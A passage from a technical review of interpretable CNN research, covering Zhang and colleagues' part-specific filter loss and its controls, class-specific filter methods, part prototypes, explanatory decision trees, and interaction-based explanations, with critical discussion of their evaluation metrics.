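| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.147 | 0.090 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.145 | 0.090 |

Part interpretability rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of network and animal. The exception was VGG-S on sheep, where it fell from 0.287 to 0.251.

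The single-category networks became less accurate. On Pascal, VGG-16 fell from 98.66% to 95.39%, more than tripling its error rate. But when the networks classified images among the six Pascal animals, accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16 and from 81.93% to 88.03% for VGG-M. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training made later learning easier, but they did not test this. The interpretable networks also had an extra layer, which the accuracy comparison does not control for.

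They also report gains with thirty categories, such as from 96.73% for the ordinary VGG-M to 97.99% for the interpretable version. These figures average thirty separate yes-or-no answers per image, so a network that always answered "no" would score 96.67%. The ordinary network is a poor baseline because it barely beat that score.

### How much the filter loss contributes

*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the extended journal version, includes controls that the conference paper lacks. One adds an ordinary layer to an ordinary network. For VGG-16 on ILSVRC, this alone lowered location instability from 0.144 to 0.121, about two fifths of the improvement seen in the interpretable network, which reached 0.085. On the bird dataset, the extra layer accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

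A more damaging control kept the mask and removed the filter loss. Without the loss, VGG-16 had a location instability of 0.094 on Pascal, slightly better than its 0.096 with the full method. The other three networks came within 0.002 of their full-method scores. By this measure, the filter loss made almost no difference to the top layer.

Location instability uses only the strongest response in each feature map, and masking leaves that response in place, so the mask's effect here isn't simply an artifact of measurement. The mask must have changed what the network learned, or what the second interpretable layer received from the first.

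The rise in part interpretability from 0.495 to 0.770 is harder to attribute to the filter loss. Zhang and colleagues state in a footnote that they evaluated filters after masking, which deletes responses far from the peak and so narrows the region that this measure compares with the annotated part. The journal version doesn't report part interpretability for either control, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from the loss.

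The filter loss affects a filter's activations even before the mask is applied. Zhang and colleagues found that, for VGG-16 on Pascal, 57% of a filter's total activation fell inside the area the mask would keep with the loss, compared with 37% without it. In the lower of the two interpretable layers, location instability on ILSVRC was 0.142 for an ordinary network, 0.136 with the mask alone and 0.118 with both the mask and the loss. The loss also made filters more specific to a category. In one six-category VGG-16, filters responded about 12 times as strongly to their own category as to others, compared with 3 times without the loss.

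The filter loss works, but less well than the headline figures suggest. Even with the loss, 43% of the activation in that VGG-16 test fell outside the masked area, and the mask had to remove it.

### What the filters learned

The conference paper says that interpretable filters usually encoded heads. In the journal version's hand-labeled results, however, the torso was the most common single label for five of the six Pascal animals, and accounted for 75% of the horse filters. Head parts made up a majority only for cats (90%) and cows (56%). This matters for the evaluation because the torso tends to lie near the middle of a cropped picture, where a filter can look stable without recognizing anything.

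Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the filters recognize something. They tried to tell birds from random images using only the strongest response of a single filter, with the best threshold chosen for each filter. In VGG-16, the average accuracy was 82.4% for interpretable filters and 72.1% for ordinary ones.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge four limitations:

- Each category gets only a few filters when there are many categories. With 512 filters and 1,000 categories, there would be about one filter for every two categories.
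- Each image must contain a single object. If there are two cats, the mask keeps only the head that produces the stronger response.
- The loss suits only high layers, because low layers mostly detect textures.
- Even in high layers, the method can't represent textures well. A tiger's stripes appear in many places at once, which is exactly what the loss penalizes.

The interpretable networks were also somewhat easier to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to an image, possibly because of the loss of textures. For VGG-M, the average change needed was about 20% smaller, but for VGG-16 the difference was slight.

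Neither version of the paper includes tests on residual networks, whose skip connections add the output of earlier layers to that of later ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that this addition leaves the patterns of several filters in a single feature map. The omission was considerable even in 2019, when residual networks were already standard.

### Filters for a class, and filters in groups

Later researchers kept the aim of specialized filters but dropped the templates. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained each filter to respond to one class or a few, rather than to an object part. Their network learns a table of gates between 0 and 1, one for each pair of filter and class, and a penalty keeps most gates near zero. In some rounds of training, the network multiplies each filter's output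 by its gate for the image's true class, so it must classify the image using mainly that class's filters. In the other rounds, and in testing, it runs without gates.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether the network needed these filters by removing the ones tied to airplanes. The network could no longer recognize airplanes, whereas an ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to airplanes. Unlike Zhang's two measures, this test shows what the filters contribute to classification. Their network was about as accurate as an ordinary one on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (91.92% versus 91.69%) but less accurate on the thousand classes of ImageNet (67.84% versus 69.76%).

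In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Shen, Wei and colleagues in Zhang's group object that the interpretable CNN can represent only parts in "ball-like areas" because of its templates. Their compositional CNN replaces the templates with groups of filters, and regroups the filters during training. The loss is lower when a filter's feature maps correlate with those of its own group and not with those of other groups. A group can then represent a region of any shape, including background such as the sky, and the loss encourages different groups to represent different things.

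Shen and colleagues also tried the older method on a residual network. On single Pascal categories, an ordinary ResNet-18 was 97.77% accurate, the interpretable version 93.30% and the compositional version 96.90%. The original method can therefore run on residual networks, but it loses 4.47 percentage points of accuracy, while the newer compositional design loses 0.87. With VGG-16 and six categories, however, the compositional CNN scored 87.51%, below both the ordinary network and the interpretable CNN.

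*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the gates with probabilities. The network learns how likely each filter is to belong to each class, then uses the probabilities for one class to sample a set of filters for each image. It samples that class from its prediction, so that the choice of filters doesn't reveal the true label. The same classifier must label the image correctly both with all the filters and with only the sampled set.

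On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way was 95.1% accurate with all its filters, 94.8% with only the selected ones, and 33.3% without them. The 33.3% figure is the most informative, because the choice of filters reflects the network's first guess, which may help the classifier when only those filters are kept. Guo and colleagues improved most measures of class specificity across ten architectures, including a vision transformer. But overall accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4% with 100 classes, and from 61.9% to 55.5% with the 200 classes of TinyImageNet.

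### Whether class-specific filters help a network

These losses are relevant to a dispute about whether networks benefit from units that respond mainly to one class. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos trained networks with a penalty that could raise or lower this selectivity. Lowering it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet by over 2%. They could cut it by a factor of 2.5 in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every model and dataset they tried.

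The interpretable CNN's gains on six categories are only weak evidence against this, because the comparison didn't control for the extra layer. The later methods fit Leavitt and Morcos's results better. Class-specific filters lower accuracy only slightly with ten classes and more with a hundred or a thousand, probably because similar classes can no longer share as many useful detectors. For example, a cat filter and a dog filter may each have to learn to detect fur. Specialized filters can still be worth having if they make a network easier to check, but there is little reason to expect them to improve accuracy.

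### Part-based models in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on parts adds an interpretable stage after a large pretrained network instead of changing the network's filters. Prototypical part networks, or ProtoPNets, for example, learn prototypes for each class, compare every patch of an image with them, and score the class by how strongly its prototypes match. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, found that several prototypes often represent the same part. In one of their examples, three of the four most active prototypes point to the area around a bird's wing. The interpretable CNN had the same weakness, since nothing in its loss stopped several filters from detecting the same part. Zhu and colleagues instead sort the patches of each class into clusters of roughly equal size and use each cluster's average as a prototype.

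*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) also does without class labels. It starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, and leaves its weights unchanged. It describes each image using at most 16 concepts from a shared dictionary of 1,024 and assigns every patch to exactly one of them. A separate code records how the concept looks in that image, such as the type of wheel. A decoder must reproduce DINOv2's summary of the whole image from this description alone. A simple classifier is 83.2% accurate on ImageNet when it uses the reproduced summary, compared with 83.4% when it uses the original. The interpretable CNN lost over three points on a much easier task.

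All these methods assume that the features at a part's location mainly describe that part. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested this by training simple classifiers to predict attributes of one part, such as the color of a bird's wing, from features located at another, such as the head. With DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, classifiers using features from the wrong part predicted the attributes almost as well as those using features from the right one.

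Real correlations could explain some of this, because a bird's head can be a good clue to the color of its wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared the result with a version in which the network processes each part separately, so no information can pass between parts. In this version, the wrong part was much less predictive. They conclude that pretrained vision transformers, including DINOv2, mix information from the whole object into the features at each part. The objection therefore applies to DisParQ's starting point, whatever its accuracy.

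The study concerns transformers, so it does not prove that Zhang's filters had the same problem, but there is good reason to suspect they did. A unit in VGG-16's top convolutional layer can receive input from a 196-by-196-pixel area of a 224-by-224-pixel image, although the pixels near the center of that area usually matter most. The mask restricts where a filter's response may appear but does not restrict which pixels produce it, so a filter that always peaks on the head could still be responding partly to the torso. Aniraj and colleagues propose finding the parts first and then processing each one in isolation, which amounts to masking the image instead of the feature map.

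## Decision trees: which parts a network used for a prediction

An explanatory graph shows which parts a network can detect, and an interpretable CNN ties each filter to one part. Neither shows how much a part contributed to a particular prediction. Zhang and colleagues designed a decision tree to show this, and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019.

The network makes the prediction, and the decision tree summarizes how the network arrived at its scores. Zhang and Zhu note in their survey that this tree does not classify inputs, unlike an ordinary decision tree, which does so through a series of tests. The tree sorts the images of one category into groups, from a few broad groups near the top to single images at the bottom. The network's predictions on the images in each group share a pattern of filter contributions, called a decision mode. For example, a network might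 recognize standing birds mainly by their heads and flying birds mainly by their wings.

### From a score to part contributions

The method starts with an interpretable CNN. The first step is to divide the category score $y$ among the filters.

For any one image, it is settled which numbers ReLU sets to zero, and the fully connected layers otherwise only multiply and add. Their combined effect on that image is a weighted sum:

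$$y = \sum_{h,w,d} g^{(h,w,d)}\, x^{(h,w,d)} + b.$$

Here $x^{(h,w,d)}$ is the activation of filter $d$ at row $h$ and column $w$. The weight $g^{(h,w,d)}$ is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that activation, and $b$ is the rest of the score. The equation is exact, but the weights differ between images because different images switch off different units.

With 512 filters and 14-by-14 feature maps, there are about 100,000 weights. Zhang and colleagues reduce them to one per filter:

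$$y \approx \mathbf{g}^T\mathbf{x} + b.$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{x}$ is a filter's total activation, divided by the filter's average strength so that filters are comparable. Each entry of $\mathbf{g}$ is the filter's average gradient over all positions, multiplied by that same average strength. The product of the two entries is the filter's contribution.

Suppose a network has three filters, with $\mathbf{g} = (0.8, 0.5, -0.3)$, $\mathbf{x} = (2, 1, 1)$ and $b = 0$. (The actual method also rescales $\mathbf{g}$ to length 1, which doesn't affect the proportions.) The contributions are 1.6, 0.5 and −0.3, and the score is 1.8. If the first two filters detect the head and the third detects the tail, the head contributes 2.1 and the tail −0.3. The head's share of the absolute contribution is $2.1/(2.1+0.3)$, or 87.5%.

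People supplied the names of the parts. For the ILSVRC animals, the researchers labeled each filter by hand. For the Pascal animals, they matched each filter to the nearest major part. For the birds, they matched it to the nearest of four landmarks (breast, forehead, nape and tail), so a filter that responded to a foot or the branch under it would still count toward one of those four.

The percentages leave out $b$, so if $b$ were 4 in the example, the head's share would still be 87.5%, even though all three filters together supplied less than a third of the score. Filters for the same part can also cancel each other out. If one head filter contributed 1 and another −1, the head's share would be zero, although the network had used both.

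Using one weight per filter can also misstate a filter's contribution. Zhang and colleagues justify it by noting that an interpretable filter has a single peak. But if all the activation is at one position, the correct weight is the gradient at that position, whereas the method averages the gradient over the whole map. If the gradient were 3 at the peak and averaged 1 elsewhere, the method would estimate the filter's contribution at about a third of its true value.

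### Grouping images into decision modes

The initial tree has a root and one leaf for each training image of the category. Each leaf holds that image's weights $\mathbf{g}_i$. The algorithm then repeatedly picks two nodes directly below the root and puts them under a new parent node.

The new node's weights must suit all its images. Its direction $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ is the average of the images' own weights, rescaled to unit length, which is the unit vector with the greatest total similarity to them. For two images with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0), which is close to both. An image with weights (0, 0, 1) would be a poor match for either.

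The node then keeps some filters and drops the rest. A list $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ has a 1 for each filter it keeps and a 0 for each filter it drops, so the node's weights are $\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\alpha} \circ \bar{\mathbf{g}}$, entry by entry. For each of its images, the node estimates the network's score as $\hat{y}_i = \mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}_i + b$. The algorithm chooses $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and $b$ to minimize

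$$\operatorname{mean}_i\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda k,$$

where the mean is over the node's images and $k$ is the number of filters it keeps. The first term penalizes errors in the estimated scores, and $\lambda$ sets the cost of each extra filter.

To decide what to merge, the algorithm balances two goals: the tree should still score images of the category above random images, and it should have few nodes below the root. The objective is

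$$\log E = \sum_{i \in \Omega^+} \big[\log P(\mathbf{x}_i) - \log Q(\mathbf{x}_i)\big] - \beta |V|.$$

$\Omega^+$ is the set of training images of the category, and $|V|$ is the number of nodes directly below the root. $P(\mathbf{x}_i)$ is high when the current tree gives image $i$ a high score relative to all the training images, and $Q$ is the same quantity for the initial tree. Each merge removes one node, for a gain of $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta = 1$, so merging continues until every remaining merge would lower the log-likelihood by at least 1. At each step, the algorithm makes the merge with the largest gain per image involved. It never undoes a merge, so an early mistake stays in the tree.

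To explain a new prediction, the program computes the image's exact weights from the network, then follows the tree down from the root, choosing at each node the child whose weights are most similar to the image's. Every node on the path gives an explanation at a different level of detail. Because the program has the exact weights before it uses the tree, the tree adds only a summary and a comparison with other images.

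### How closely the tree matches the network

Zhang and colleagues built trees for AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16, with each network trained to tell one animal category from random pictures. They measured how well a node's filter contributions fit the image's own contributions, $\mathbf{g}_i \circ \mathbf{x}_i$. A fit of 1 is perfect, and contributions with the wrong sign count as zero. A node whose filter contributions were all a quarter of the image's own would score 0.25.

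These are the averages for VGG-16, whose own accuracy on ILSVRC was 96.7%:

| Tree layer | Nodes, ILSVRC | Fit, ILSVRC | Fit, Pascal | Fit, birds | Accuracy, ILSVRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 94.4% |
| 5th | 31.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 89.0% |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 88.7% |
| 50th | 236.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 88.6% |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 88.7% |
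| Leaves | one per image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |

The second layer, with four or five nodes, is the only one a person could easily read in full, and it fits worst. Each leaf holds its own image's weights, so the leaves score 1.00 by construction. The researchers say they are more interested in the high-level nodes, which have the weakest support.

The published formula doesn't make clear whether the researchers averaged the fit over filters or compared totals, so it is hard to judge how bad a fit of 0.23 is. If they averaged, dropping hundreds of unimportant filters would lower the fit sharply but do little harm. If they compared totals, the second layer misrepresents most of what the filters contributed. The other networks had better fits at this level, between 0.33 and 0.47.

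The second layer's accuracy is within 2.3 points of the network's, but this doesn't show that the tree matches the network's predictions, because accuracy is measured against the correct labels. The second layer of the VGG-M tree for Pascal was 95.7% accurate and the network 94.2%, so the two must have disagreed on some images. A faithful summary would have reproduced the network's mistakes. Accuracy is also lower in the deeper layers of the tree, even though the fit is better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the design, which looks for patterns in images of the category and ignores random images.

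A deeper problem with the fit is that its reference values, $\mathbf{g}_i \circ \mathbf{x}_i$, come from the same linear approximation as the tree. The fit therefore measures how much the tree loses by grouping images and dropping filters, but not errors in the approximation itself, such as those from averaging the gradients.

Only one test checks the contributions against the network's behavior. The researchers deleted the activations of all the filters assigned to a part, ran the rest of the network, and took the drop in the score as the part's true contribution. This test is suitable because removing all of a part's activations can switch other units on or off, which the linear formula doesn't predict. For the birds, the average error at the second layer was 0.013 of the score. It was largest for the breast (0.028) and smallest for the forehead (0.004).

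The formula in the paper averages signed errors. If the tree overestimated a part's contribution by 0.2 in one image and underestimated it by 0.2 in the next, the average error would be zero. The error is also a fraction of the whole score, not of the part's contribution, so an error of 0.005 for the tail could be trivial or could be half of what the tail contributed. If the researchers computed the error as printed, the result shows little systematic bias but doesn't show that individual explanations are accurate, which averaging absolute errors would have tested.

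Zhang and colleagues accept that the tree "just provides an approximate explanation for CNN predictions". They say this is because the filter loss only roughly matches filters to parts and the nodes leave out minor filters. The concession is fair, but it fits poorly with their promise to clarify the specific reason for each prediction.

The tree also needs a network with part-specific filters, so someone with an ordinary classifier would have to retrain it, and the tree would then explain the retrained version. In principle, the method could use parts found in other ways, such as with an explanatory graph, but the researchers expected the filter loss to give more meaningful features. Each network in the experiments separated one category from random pictures, so the results show what made a picture look like a bird, but not why a network would choose "cat" over "dog".

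### Trees that make the classification themselves

Most other work on trees and neural networks avoids the question of fit by letting the tree make the prediction. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a tree to imitate a network's outputs. Each inner node converts a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability of taking the right-hand branch, and each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the classes. On handwritten digits, a tree with eight levels of decisions was 94.45% accurate when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when it also learned from the network, which scored 99.21%. The path to a leaf fully explains the tree's answer but not the network's, since the tree, in Frosst and Hinton's words, "works in a completely different way".

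In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) replaced only a network's last layer with a neural-backed decision tree. They turned each class's final-layer weights into a leaf and grouped similar classes under shared nodes, so a prediction might go from "animal" to "mammal" to "cat". With a ResNet-18, the tree was 94.82% accurate on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, compared with 94.97% for the original network. The nodes separate groups of classes but don't show which parts or textures led to each choice.

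Wan and colleagues also tested their explanations on people, which Zhang's group did not do for its tree. Participants saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. They were right in 237 of 600 responses with the tree's explanations and 87 of 600 with heat maps. Guessing would give about 200, so the tree helped only a little and the heat maps misled people. In another test, with heavily blurred images, participants agreed with the tree's prediction 52% of the time. Wan and colleagues count this as greater trust, but much of it was misplaced, because the tree was right only 30% of the time.

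The neural prototype tree, or ProtoTree, is closest to what Zhang and colleagues wanted. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) describes a tree in which each node compares the image with a learned patch, such as a red throat, and the closeness of the best match determines the route. A tree with about 200 patches identified 200 bird species with 82.2% accuracy, using about eight decisions per image. The best conventional network in the comparison reached 87.5%. Following only the most likely path gave the same answer as using the whole tree 99.9% of the time, so reading that one path is almost always enough to see how the tree reached its answer. Some of the patches were background. One node distinguished a gray catbird from a black tern by whether a green leaf was present, a bias that Zhang's list of four bird landmarks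 would have hidden.

Like Zhang's method, a more recent one starts from the fact that a ReLU network is linear for any one pattern of active units. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) convert the whole network into a tree that sends each input to the correct linear formula. The tree gives exactly the same outputs as the network, so there is no need to measure how well it fits. But each node combines many inputs, and Monke and colleagues concede that the trees may be too complex to understand, so they use them to compute the importance of each input instead. They also warn that the method may still scale poorly to image tasks.

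The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, which uses the same layer, a CNN's last convolutional layer, but extracts logical rules from its filters instead of a tree. One rule classifies a room as a bedroom if the filters detect a bed and a pillow but no sink. This rule depends on a combination of detections, unlike a list of contributions.

For newer systems that combine vision and language, the tree can be a series of questions in plain English. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on four datasets. In all twelve combinations, it did worse than asking for the label directly. The models often identified which attributes a class should have but failed to recognize them in the image. One of the three was GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models, so newer ones may do better.

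### From named parts to interactions

Zhang's laboratory has since moved from studying parts detected by filters to studying interactions between inputs. In an early paper on these interactions, *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues looked for groups of inputs that a network uses together. They built on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

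An interaction is the extra effect that a group of inputs has on the output when all of them are present. To measure it, one hides parts of the input and records how the output changes. Let $v(T)$ be the output when only the inputs in $T$ are visible. The interaction of a group $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

The interaction between two inputs is the output with both visible, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. Suppose a bird score is 0 with the eye and beak both hidden, 1 with only the eye visible, 0.5 with only the beak visible, and 4 with both visible. The interaction is $4 - 1 - 0.5 + 0 = 2.5$. The decision tree has no such term, since each node adds up separate filter contributions.

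This is an AND interaction, because hiding either region removes the effect. The laboratory also uses OR interactions, which take effect when at least one input in the group is visible. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) applies interactions to the fine-tuning of language models. It describes how to split the output into an AND component and an OR component so that as few interactions as possible matter.

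The laboratory says it does this work because it is dissatisfied with earlier explanations. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) describes a "long-standing disappointment" with the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations and cites a warning that inaccurate ones can do harm when the stakes are high. Deng (2025), who also works on interactions, made related complaints in the talk *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, saying that popular methods may give the same explanation for "cat" and "dog" and that explanations often fail to help people improve a network. The complaint about faithfulness applies to the decision tree too, because its readable layers fit poorly.

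In the latest account, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) also give a reason for moving away from filters. They argue that interactions belong to the network as a whole and carry over between images and between models in a way that individual neurons do not. For image classifiers, they divided an early feature map into 25 blocks and selected the ten most active as inputs. Hiding or showing each of the ten gives 1,024 combinations and about 2,000 possible interactions. Across all the models they tested, including language models, an average of 10 to 79 interactions per input had a substantial effect. The 100 strongest reproduced the outputs for all the combinations with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is exact.

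This is a much closer match than the decision tree achieved, and the comparison is with the network's real outputs rather than another approximation. It is less impressive than it sounds because the method chooses the interactions to match those same outputs within a small tolerance, so it compresses known results rather than predicting new ones. It needs surprisingly few interactions, although the fitting procedure contributes to this by favoring small effects. The number of network runs also doubles with each added input, and using all 25 blocks would require over 33 million runs per image. Only ten blocks were therefore varied while the other 15 stayed visible, so the result describes only what the chosen ten add to the rest.

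Zhou, Ren and Zhang (2025), in *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, also use the interactions to explain how networks learn, which the decision tree could not address. In the 2026 experiments, a VGG-16 first strengthened interactions among a few inputs and weakened larger ones, then strengthened the larger ones again as it began to overfit, or memorize its training images. The small interactions were also more likely to reappear in a second network trained on different images.

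This work still uses named parts, but people now supply them at the start. To test whether interactions carry over between faces, Zhang and colleagues marked nine regions, such as the nose and the left eye, on 50 pictures of people wearing glasses. A list of the 100 most common interactions covered 83% of those that mattered in a typical picture. For nine parts of a motorbike, recorded as points in three dimensions, the figure was 69%. Because annotators chose the parts in both cases, these results show how a network combines those parts, but not whether it divides a face or a motorbike in the same way.
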